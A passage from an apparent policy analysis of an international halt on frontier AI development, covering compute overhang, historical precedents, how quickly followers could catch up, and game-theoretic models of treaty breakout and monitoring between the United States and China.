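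A halt also interrupts the feedback from AI progress to further progress. AI tools speed up research, sales pay for larger training runs, users' conversations provide training data, and advanced systems attract researchers to the labs that build them. Stein-Perlman concludes that a full return to the old curve is even less realistic than the need for experience alone would suggest, because the curve depended on these effects. How much of this feedback a halt removes depends on what it forbids. If companies are allowed to keep selling their existing models, they keep much of the revenue and data, and if they are allowed to train new models but not release them, they keep learning how to build stronger ones.

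### The search for precedents

Heninger tried to find out whether other technologies had caught up after a pause. He looked for cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, had stopped a technology's progress while an important input kept improving. If progress then returned to its old trend because of the better input, he would count it as an overhang.

He looked through several hundred graphs from the Performance Curve Database and from 21 case studies in an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in technology. Most of the database's 135 entries track a technology's cost and production over time. He also thought of technologies that governments had banned and then fully legalised. He found one near-match, the land speed record.

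The land speed record rose steadily until 1939, was not broken again until 1947, and rose little until 1963, when it shot up for two years. The Second World War ended record attempts but produced the input behind this jump, the jet engine, which at first went only into military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service, and a jet-powered car first took the record in 1963. Even in this case, the record did not quite reach its pre-war trend, and it soon stalled again. Heninger also notes that few people had much reason to try. The most expensive record cars cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, and with more at stake someone might have built a jet car earlier, which would have made the jump more gradual.

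Two other graphs look more like an overhang but have a different cause. The capacity of optical cables grew steadily, paused, and then rose quickly back to its trend. Each earlier generation of cable had needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three, so it came late and brought a larger gain. The energy of particle accelerators also rose in bursts, because each design ran into diminishing returns until physicists invented another. In both cases progress stopped because the next step was hard, and nobody was holding back an advance that was ready to use, so these graphs can't show what happens when a government lifts a ban.

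Heninger considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient. He could not find comparable production costs from before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price. He also pointed to American nuclear reactors, which were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. If costs had kept falling at the earlier rate, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper, but even advocates of looser rules hope only for a tenfold drop.

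He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if a ban ended at all. Separately, he doubts that most temporary bans really are temporary. The several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of those technologies never went through an externally imposed pause followed by a complete release, so they can't show whether progress catches up after one. Only a handful of cases are relevant, and in the closest of them progress partly caught up.

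### Warships and other objections

Readers of the study raised several counterexamples. One cited the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which largely stopped the construction of new battleships. The treaty system ended in 1936, and the United States then built warships very quickly during the Second World War. This reader estimated that the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the war, counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one. Aircraft had kept improving while the treaty limited ships, which made carriers far more useful once building resumed.

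Heninger found figures on the total tonnage of many navies. They seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy, possibly one for Italy's, and none for the other great powers. But a naval historian convinced him that the data were unreliable. They mixed warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, and some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also argued that the size of a navy mostly reflects how much a country chooses to spend on it, which depends on the international situation. The historian agreed that the war explained the number of carriers.

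This is a good reason not to treat the warships as proof that technology catches up by itself. It offers less reassurance about AI, because a consolidation regime could well collapse in a crisis, when governments are willing to spend heavily. The naval case would then be a precedent for the spending, though not necessarily for the technical progress.

Another reader thought nuclear power did have an overhang, because there were better reactor designs that nobody had built. If the rules were relaxed, this reader expected growth to be slow for years while the industry trained workers and rebuilt its suppliers, and faster afterwards. Several people thought Heninger's one-word summary, "No", was too strong given the land speed record. He replied that the examples in the study only look somewhat like overhangs, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs that look nothing like one.

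### Whether computing is a special kind of input

Catching up may be easier in AI than in reactors or cars because the main input is chips, which developers can buy or rent and use to run many different methods. The builders of jet cars, by contrast, had to design a new vehicle around the engine. However, AI is one of the largest markets for these chips. Heninger points out that record-breaking cars make up almost none of the demand for jet engines, so jet engines improved regardless, whereas a ban on AI progress would also reduce demand for AI chips and slow their improvement. That slowdown would not affect the chips already in data centres.

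Stein-Perlman is also uncertain how much a lab gains by spending more. At one extreme, a lab can convert money efficiently into compute, and compute alone determines how capable a model is. At the other, spending much more than anyone has spent before gains almost nothing. He again expects the truth to lie in between.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) examines computing problems including chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, and attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in them to computing power. It also finds that compute had to grow exponentially to produce steady gains. If AI is similar, a hundredfold increase in compute yields about twice the improvement of a tenfold increase. Developers who enlarge their biggest runs fivefold a year normally need almost three years to scale up a hundredfold. A lab that could efficiently use a hundredfold stock of compute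 would therefore gain roughly three years of compute-driven progress at once.

A few experiments have tested hardware and software separately. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested solvers, programs that work out whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three dating from 2016 to 2019, each on a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The table shows how many of 200 problems the solvers in each group could solve.

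| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 37 to 73 (average 53) | 71 to 93 (average 80) |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 77 to 106 (average 94) | 188 to 195 (average 191) |

Fichte and colleagues asked whether hardware or software had contributed more, and found that software had contributed slightly more. Their table can also be used to estimate the effect of a halt. If solver research had stopped in 2003 while computers kept improving, the old programs would have solved about 80 problems on the new machines when research resumed, up from 53 on the old machines but far below the 191 achieved with uninterrupted research. New hardware alone would have recovered about a fifth of the gain, and the rest would still have required new solver research.

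The figure is higher for chess. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a 2021 test, played the 2013 version of Stockfish, a leading chess program, against the 2021 version. A good desktop computer in 2021 was about eight times as fast as one in 2013, and that speedup closed 30% to 50% of the gap in playing strength, depending on which of two rating lists was used to measure the gap. The old version needed about 32 times the compute to draw level. The test covered only fast games. It was a response to *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for such experiments to learn how easy it is to improve software.

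An earlier test covers the opposite situation, in which hardware stands still and research continues. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports in 2020 that Stockfish 8, slowed to the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994, would still play at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat in 1997. Better software gave as much improvement as about ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude more compute. So if a regime froze compute but allowed research, developers could still make a lot of progress without breaking the limit. A chess program based on a neural network needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach the same level on old hardware, and some neural networks would not fit on such machines.

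A method for building language models can be worth more on large machines than on small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, the advantage is about 77-fold.

The solver and chess tests vary the compute for running a finished program, which differs from training an AI model. They still suggest why catch-up would be partial. New machines help old methods immediately, but the gain is much larger when the methods have also improved. If a regime stopped research as well as training, developers would restart with old methods on new machines, like the old solvers on the 2019 computer.

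### Gan's replay result

In Gan's model, as noted earlier, a lab that waits a year can keep to the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The same model makes it possible to calculate how fast the lab could go if it used more. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, an estimate that Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project. The pace of progress in the model is

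pace = *φ* × √(research compute)

where *φ* measures how productive research is with the AI available at the time. Quadrupling the research compute therefore doubles the pace.

Imagine two identical labs, one of which starts a year late. The first lab starts with compute *K* and uses half of it to improve its AI. Compute quadruples every year, so the second lab starts with 4*K* and needs only an eighth of it to match that *K*/2. As both labs grow, the late lab always has four times the compute the first lab had at the same stage, so an eighth of it still matches the first lab's research compute. It also has equally capable AI to help it, so it progresses at the same pace and reaches every milestone exactly 12 months after the first lab. Gan calls this a replay.

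A lab that replays behaves as the delay model predicts, but only because it chooses not to use more of its compute. If it spends the full half on improving its AI, it starts with four times as much research compute as the first lab started with, so at first it progresses twice as fast. By the end it passes each level of capability only about 1.35 times as fast as the first lab did, because it reaches that level sooner after starting and its compute has had less time to grow. It makes the same progress in 11.2 months that took the first lab 18. The early milestones still arrive almost a full year late, but Gan calculates that the last one is only 5.2 months late, which means the lab has recovered nearly seven of the 12 months.

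The table applies the same formula to longer pauses and slower chip growth to show how much the result depends on both. It gives the time from restart to the end of the period for a lab that spends half its compute on research, if the period would have taken 18 months without a pause.

| Length of pause | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
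| 1 year | 11.2 months | 15.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 11.4 months |
| 5 years | 1.0 month | 8.3 months |

If compute grows fourfold a year, a year and a half of progress takes less than four months after a three-year pause. If it grows 1.4-fold a year, roughly the rate for US data centres if construction levelled off, the same progress takes almost a year. A lab racing others after a collapse would have little reason to limit research to an eighth of its compute. It might use all of it, which would cut the time needed after a one-year pause from 11.2 months to 8.6.

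The lab in Gan's model loses no staff, investors or experience while it waits, so the model overstates how fast the restart would be. The lab also gains no new algorithms during the pause, so the model understates that speed if research continues. Under a strict halt, the evidence on chip demand makes steady fourfold growth doubtful. The pattern deserves more weight than any one number: catch-up is partial after a short pause, and the restart gets faster the longer chips accumulate.

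### When AI systems do the research

Much of the research capacity lost in a halt is human, because researchers change careers, forget details and need time to form new teams. AI systems that can do research avoid these losses, since their weights stay the same during a pause and additional chips can run more copies. If a halt begins after such systems exist, the loss of talent is therefore a much weaker reason to expect progress to resume slowly.

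In Gan's model, research with the AI at the end of the period is ten times as fast as at the start, for the same compute. Combined with the growth in compute, this speeds up progress so much that the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. If a pause began at that halfway point, a lab would, by the same formula, cover the remaining half about six and a half weeks after a one-year pause ended, or about 12 days after a three-year pause.

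Twelve days is probably too short. Researchers, human or artificial, have to see the results of one experiment before designing the next, and some training runs take weeks however many chips are available. One reader of Heninger's study made the same point about technology in general, that a restart can only go so fast because some steps must happen in sequence. But even if these limits made the restart several times slower, it would still take only a couple of months.

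The timing of a halt therefore matters as much as its length. A halt that begins before AI can do much research prevents AI from speeding up its own development, and developers restart with people who need to rebuild their field. If the halt begins later, developers restart with AIs that can already speed up research. Under Plan A, a defector could immediately reassign its expert-level AIs to capability research. Under Plan S, developers would have to repeat more steps with fewer people who remember how, though any existing models that can already help with research would shorten the work.

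## How many actors could jump ahead at once

The third premise of the overhang objection is that several developers could restart quickly after a halt, because many governments and companies would hold the necessary chips, methods and models. If only one developer could restart quickly, it could set its own pace. A halt can make it more likely that several could by letting weaker developers catch up.

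### How a halt narrows leads

A halt makes it easier for followers to catch the leader, who would otherwise keep advancing. Suppose the leading lab stops at a capability of 100, while two rivals at 90 and 80 each gain 10 points a year until they reach the same limit. After two years all three are at 100, and if the limit then disappears, they start the next stage together.

How much the leading developers' advantage shrinks depends on whom the regime restrains. If it freezes everyone where they are, the leads survive. A cap on training runs lets those leads narrow, since developers below the cap can keep improving until they reach it. Plan A deliberately narrows the leads by making research public. Under Plan S, followers could catch up only through secret research, and companies that were ahead when the treaty began would still have their stronger models.

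A simple formula gives the time a follower with less compute needs to match a leader who has stopped:

years to parity = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly algorithmic progress)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and the compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must make its methods ten times as efficient. If efficiency triples each year, its methods are nine times as efficient after two years, so it needs slightly longer. The table uses the historical rate of algorithmic progress and the highest catch-up estimate.

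| Follower's compute | 3-fold progress a year | 60-fold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 2.1 years | about 7 months |
| A hundredth of the leader's | 4.2 years | about 13 months |

Carlsmith makes the same calculation using the estimate that compute requirements halve every eight months. A rogue developer with 10% of the compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of 1.4 to 3.9 years for the developer with 10%. Carlsmith cautions that a pause would probably slow this decline in compute requirements and that automated research could speed it up.

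The formula holds the follower's compute constant. A follower starting with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 1.6 years instead of 2.1 if its stock of chips grew 1.4-fold a year. The formula also assumes that the follower keeps innovating at the same rate with nobody ahead to learn from. That assumption is doubtful, especially for the 60-fold rate.

### How much followers take from the leader

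The best evidence concerns Chinese labs. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that these labs were 6 to 7 months behind the US frontier and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American advances.

The estimate relies largely on work by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The top US labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, this should give the US labs a lead of about 13 months. The Institute estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. It based this partly on experiments in which DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American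 chips* compares the benefit to having four times as many chips. This is consistent with the Institute's figure, because a sixteenfold increase in compute is two successive fourfold increases, so one of them would close half the gap.

ChinaTalk describes the evidence on distillation as scarce and suspects that followers benefit more from following overall than from distillation alone. Specialised training data becomes much cheaper a few months after the frontier labs buy it, some research ideas leak, and spies may steal others. The real lag may also be longer than 7 months, because the usual comparison uses public release dates and Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the US lead. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double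 without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers more generally how a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. The lab could invent better methods, but this seems unlikely to close the gap, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute and the richest labs probably have the best researchers. Google, for example, produced the transformer, and OpenAI produced the first reasoning models. The lab could also copy the leaders' methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy too, and they keep advancing while the follower trains its version. Distillation mainly helps the follower, because a leader has no better model to learn from. Epoch tentatively guesses that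 distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

Some Chinese developers see the same limit. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Anthropic's Claude could at best keep closing the gap and was unlikely to put ByteDance ahead.

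Halting the leader would therefore slow its followers, though probably not at first, because they could still learn from models already on the market unless the regime withdrew them. The 6-to-7-month lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, how long the follower still needs to catch up is a separate question, and any answer is a forecast.

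The parity formula gives a rough estimate of how long a follower would need to reach parity. With a sixteenth of the leader's compute and 3-fold progress a year, a follower working alone would need about 2.5 years. If distillation has already reduced the disadvantage from 16-fold to 4-fold, closing the rest would take about 15 months. At the 60-fold rate, a 16-fold disadvantage would disappear in about eight months. That is close to the lag observed now, which suggests that the 60-fold rate applies when followers still have a leader to follow.

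A follower that caught up with the frozen frontier would have to find the next improvement itself. Followers' dependence on the leader therefore makes them less likely to overtake it during the halt, but does little to stop several of them from reaching the point where the leader stopped, which is all the third premise requires.

Chinese labs may also lose much of this help before any halt begins. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. ChinaTalk notes that coding skills are especially hard to protect because the model's edits and tests usually run on the customer's own computer, which lets the customer record each step. If the defences hold, Chinese labs would start further behind but lose less from a halt in the United States.

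ChinaTalk concludes that limiting US labs' compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If US labs instead kept developing but held back each release for longer, the true gap might not shrink at all, because Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from. These conclusions assume that the United States keeps making progress. In a halt lasting several years, even slow followers would have time to catch up.

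### Open models as a starting point

Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so a newcomer can start from one of those instead of training its own. It would therefore begin roughly as far behind the frontier as the best open models are.

Estimates of this lag moved in both directions during 2026. In July, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that a gap of three to six months might grow to nine after the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American labs made distillation harder.

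Even a nine-month lag is short compared with a three-year halt. If the regime let developers publish anything up to the frozen frontier, open models might reach it within a year or two. Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and the weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive. Someone who stole the leader's weights would not have to wait at all. In each case, though, the newcomer would only match the leader's frozen model and would still need chips and skilled people to go further.

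### Who has the chips

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

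The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Just Security cites an October 2025 analysis by the US Federal Reserve that gives the United States about 74% of high-end AI compute and China 14%. The two estimates probably count different things, but both put China far behind. Other countries have an even smaller share of frontier training compute. Poleg reports in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated frontier training compute in Epoch's database of notable models.

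Companies that build frontier models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest US developers had available in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
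| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and much else. Other actors could in principle use these chips for frontier research, but many of the chips belong to the same cloud companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding up the compute of both the cloud companies and the labs that rent from them may therefore count some chips twice.

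China's share of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 was just over 5%, or about a million, as many as Meta's AI lab had. If the Chinese government pooled these chips, it would have one project the size of a leading American lab. If six companies split them equally, each would have about 170,000, a tenth of OpenAI's total. Rented and smuggled chips would add to these totals.

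### How many could make a critical attempt within a year

Nobody knows how far beyond today's frontier a critical attempt would be. A possible stand-in is the amount of progress that takes 18 months without a pause in Gan's model. The next table extends the earlier calculation for a three-year pause to smaller labs, assuming that every lab restarts from the same capability and spends half its compute on research.

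| Compute relative to the largest lab | Chips grow 4-fold a year | Chips grow 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.6 months | 11.4 months |
| A third | 5.8 months | about 19 months |
| A tenth | 9.4 months | 2.6 years |
| A hundredth | about 21 months | 6 years |

If chips accumulated slowly, only the largest labs would finish in about a year. Assuming the 2025 proportions still held, the five US developers would take 11 to 18 months, or 8 to 13 if they put all their compute into research. A pooled Chinese project would fall within the same range. About six actors could therefore finish in roughly a year, though some would take slightly longer.

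If the supply of chips kept growing fourfold a year, any lab with more than about a twentieth of the leader's compute would finish within 12 months. Several Chinese companies would then qualify on their own, and so might a few smaller developers or cloud companies elsewhere. A dozen or more actors seems plausible, though this is a guess based on a simple model. Many more would have enough hardware, but not all of them employ people who can do frontier research.

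The regime's design would affect how many actors could try to jump ahead. Plan A, with dozens of firms at the frontier and data centres still expanding, might leave dozens of actors able to try. Plan S gathers nearly all chips into monitored facilities, so after a collapse the number would depend mainly on which governments controlled those facilities and whether they returned the chips to companies. A longer halt would add actors if research continued.

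Governments could also reduce the number of actors after an international agreement failed. The five largest developers are all American, so a US law could still hold them back or merge them into one project even if China had left the treaty. The United States could also cut off some of China's compute. 80,000 Hours expects about two thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027, and says that renting is the biggest channel. Providers can stop renting out chips overnight, but chips already in China would keep working. If the American and Chinese governments both kept firm control at home, they might be the only two actors able to move quickly after a collapse. The third premise is strongest if domestic limits fail together with the international ones.

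## Breakout and the time left to respond

Having many actors able to jump ahead does no harm while the regime's limits hold. The objection's fourth premise is that those limits end abruptly, which could happen if a party breaks them. A breakout is a party's move, secret or open, past the regime's limits towards a decisive lead. Its danger depends largely on the response window, the time between when the other parties could detect the breakout and when they could no longer answer it. If the window is long, they can restart their own programmes or attack the defector's data centres, and a government that expects this has less reason to cheat.

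### Breakout time for nuclear weapons

The concept of breakout comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a former senior nuclear inspector defines breakout time as the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, or about 27 kg. This time matters because rivals can still act during it. Iran Watch's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* describes a breakout as a fait accompli, in which the country gets the capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can stop it. Thielmann objects that the narrow definition leaves out the remaining steps to a weapon, since a country with enough uranium gas for one bomb does not yet have one. The same problem arises with AI, because a country that catches up with its rival does not yet have a decisive lead.

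Breakout time depends heavily on what a country has already stockpiled. Before an interim deal in 2013, analysts put Iran's breakout time at two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Iran then held about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, and reaching 20% takes about 90% of the work of reaching weapons grade. That stockpile was an overhang in the sense used here, because only a rule and a short final step separated Iran from the material for a bomb.

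The 2015 nuclear deal, which has since collapsed, limited Iran's stockpile, enrichment and research. As the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains, the negotiators wanted to make breakout harder and less attractive, but did not expect to make it impossible. The limits were meant to keep breakout time at 12 months or more for over a decade.

### Secret violation and open withdrawal

US intelligence agencies thought Iran would be more likely to use secret facilities than declared ones if it decided to build a bomb. Analysts call this a "sneak-out". A country breaking an AI agreement would face a similar choice. If it worked in secret, it could use only the chips that inspectors had missed, but it might have months before anyone noticed. If it openly expelled the inspectors, it could use every chip on its territory, but its rivals would know at once. It could also do both, by working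 out better training methods in secret and then seizing its monitored data centres, in which case its rivals would see only the seizure.

Open withdrawal may even be legal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes that members of an AI treaty should be able to leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The clause is meant for cases where a country outside the treaty gets enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to act by the time it finished. If a member instead withdrew to seek a lead, the others would have the same four months to prepare. Finke would omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

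Detecting a breakout is only the first step in responding to it. A 1989 US government assessment of the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, distinguished collecting information from judging whether the cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. The design of an agreement can slow those countermeasures. Some proposals would build the rules into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a defector might secretly spend a long time learning how to get around such rules. Once the others found out, they would still have to learn how to unlock their own chips, and the defector could use that time to extend its lead.

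### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan has tried to calculate how long the response window would be and how it would change. His model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning methods that spread to it from the leader:

follower's progress per month = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

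Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6% in Gan's calibration. The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better AI.

As a simplified example, suppose the follower is 30 points behind the leader and gains 5 points a month, 4 from diffusion and 1 from its own research. At that speed, it is six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes, so its monthly gain falls to 3 points when it is 15 points behind and to about 1 just before it draws level. It therefore needs about 12 months to catch up instead of six.

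If both countries halt under an agreement and the follower later breaks out in secret, the gap is 30 points whenever the breakout starts. But Gan assumes that compute keeps quadrupling every year during the pause, which doubles the pace of the follower's own research each year. That research would start at 2 points a month after one year of compliance and at 4 after two.

| Months into the pause when the breakout starts | Own research, points a month | Catch-up time, simplified example | Catch-up time, Gan's full model |
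|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.1 months | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 1.4 | 10.1 months | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 2 | 8.2 months | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 2.8 | 6.6 months | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 4 | 5.2 months | 5.74 months |

Over those two years, the time left to respond to a breakout would fall by more than half, even though an inspector comparing the two countries' models would see no change. Gan measures the response window from the start of the secret advance until the follower draws level, minus any time the leader needs to restart. A plan that works at the start of the pause can therefore fail later. If the leader takes ten months to discover a breakout, it can still respond in time to one that begins at the start of the pause. If the breakout begins a year later, the follower will have overtaken the leader before the leader discovers it.

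### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan then asks when both countries would choose to comply. He assigns a country 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival breaks out. A country that is caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because the weighted average of 1.0 and 3.2 is then 2.5, the same as when both hold back.

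As the window shrinks, inspectors need to work faster to keep that 32% chance, and faster inspection costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from holding back together instead of racing. At Gan's assumed cost of 27 per unit of monitoring, the shortest window that still works is

ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / (1.5 / 27) ≈ 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to this level 18.9 months into the pause. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

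The last date at which cooperation is sustainable depends heavily on the terms. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is sustainable until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If the leader needs two months to restart after finding a violation, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

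Gan also suggests requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and verifying that they do. In his example, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. That makes cooperation more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. A window of 5.44 months is then enough to support cooperation, which can be sustained until month 25.5.

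Deterrence in this sense makes cheating a bad bet, but a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, when the window is longest, would take more than three times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to pay for in Gan's example.

### How far to trust the dates

This is a single-author working paper, and its payoffs and calibration are assumptions. Gan writes that the values he gives to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The 12-month catch-up time is also an input, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

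Whether the agreement holds depends heavily on the payoffs. In Gan's own model of AI development, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. When he uses that model's risks in the game, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so a threat to restart deters nobody. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement can be supported only until month 10.4. With a lower estimate of the danger, cooperation is worth less and the agreement fails almost immediately at the baseline monitoring cost.

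Another weakness is that the defector may gain only a temporary lead. In Gan's model, if the leader did nothing for the whole 36 months, the follower would overtake the frozen frontier, but the leader would then restart and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for an attack.

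The assumption about chips may matter most. In the simplified example, the window takes about 17 months to fall to 6.89 months if compute quadruples every year, but nearly six years at the slower rate of 1.4-fold a year used earlier. The window shrinks as long as chips keep accumulating, but this could take anywhere from one year to several to undermine an agreement.

### Rivals that are more equal

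Gan's follower depends heavily on the leader, so he also tests what happens when the two countries are closer.

| Follower | Catch-up time at the start | Cooperation supportable until |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | month 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | month 2.5 |
| Six months behind, keeps pace without diffusion | 6.0 months | never |
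| Six months behind, same compute as the leader | 4.4 months | never |

The last follower needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the first. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even then, at least at the start, because a window of 3.45 months would be enough.

If the two countries are equally capable, a cheater is ahead at once, and monitoring can't catch it before it passes its rival. An agreement can then work only if a breakout needs a large lead to be decisive. If that lead is 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4, but if six months' worth is enough, it can't be sustained at all. Unequal stakes can also shorten an agreement. A follower that expects only 45% of the control after a race, instead of half, gains less from cooperating, and the last date an agreement can work moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

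The United States and China are currently closer to the unequal case, but a long regime could change that, especially one like Plan A that makes research public. Plan A's pause begins when AI is at the level of top human experts, whereas Gan assumes the leader stops at AI that can automate software engineering. More capable AI would speed up a defector's research, so the windows he estimates are probably too long for Plan A if chips accumulate as he assumes.

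### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by breaking out whatever the other does, so only the threat of a response deters them. Carlsmith doubts that AI development has to be a prisoner's dilemma. In his example from earlier, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing and waiting can then both be stable, which game theorists call a stag hunt.

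Whether these risks produce a stag hunt depends on how bad each country thinks a world led by its rival would be. In the next table, extinction has a value of 0 for each country, and a world it leads has a value of 1. A shared outcome is assumed to be worth the average of winning and losing, and each side is assumed to be equally likely to win if both rush.

| | If a rival-led world is worth 0.5 | If a rival-led world is worth 0 |
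|---|---|---|
| Neither country rushes | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Only your country rushes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0.20 | 0 |

In the middle column, waiting is the best reply to a rival that waits. In the last column, rushing is always better, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma even though the risks are the same. The change happens when a government values a world led by its rival at about 0.11, so mutual restraint is stable unless a government thinks that world is almost as bad as extinction.

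Restraint can still fail in a stag hunt, because each side needs some confidence that the other will wait. With the values in the middle column, a country should wait only if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that its rival will wait. Carlsmith warns that a government that assumes its rival will defect can cause that defection. Inspections would be useful even if nobody wanted to cheat, because they would give each side a reason to expect restraint.

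The same reasoning applies to Gan's numbers. He assumes that a breakout by one country carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the risk were above 34%, even a successful breakout would be worth less than mutual restraint under his formula, and neither country would need deterring. A government that expected to lose control of its own superintelligence would have little reason to build it in secret. But a government that dismissed the danger would still see a prisoner's dilemma, even if the risk were that high. A regime that relies on the parties' fear of AI is therefore vulnerable to a change of government, or to research that makes a breakout look safe.

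### What inspectors can check

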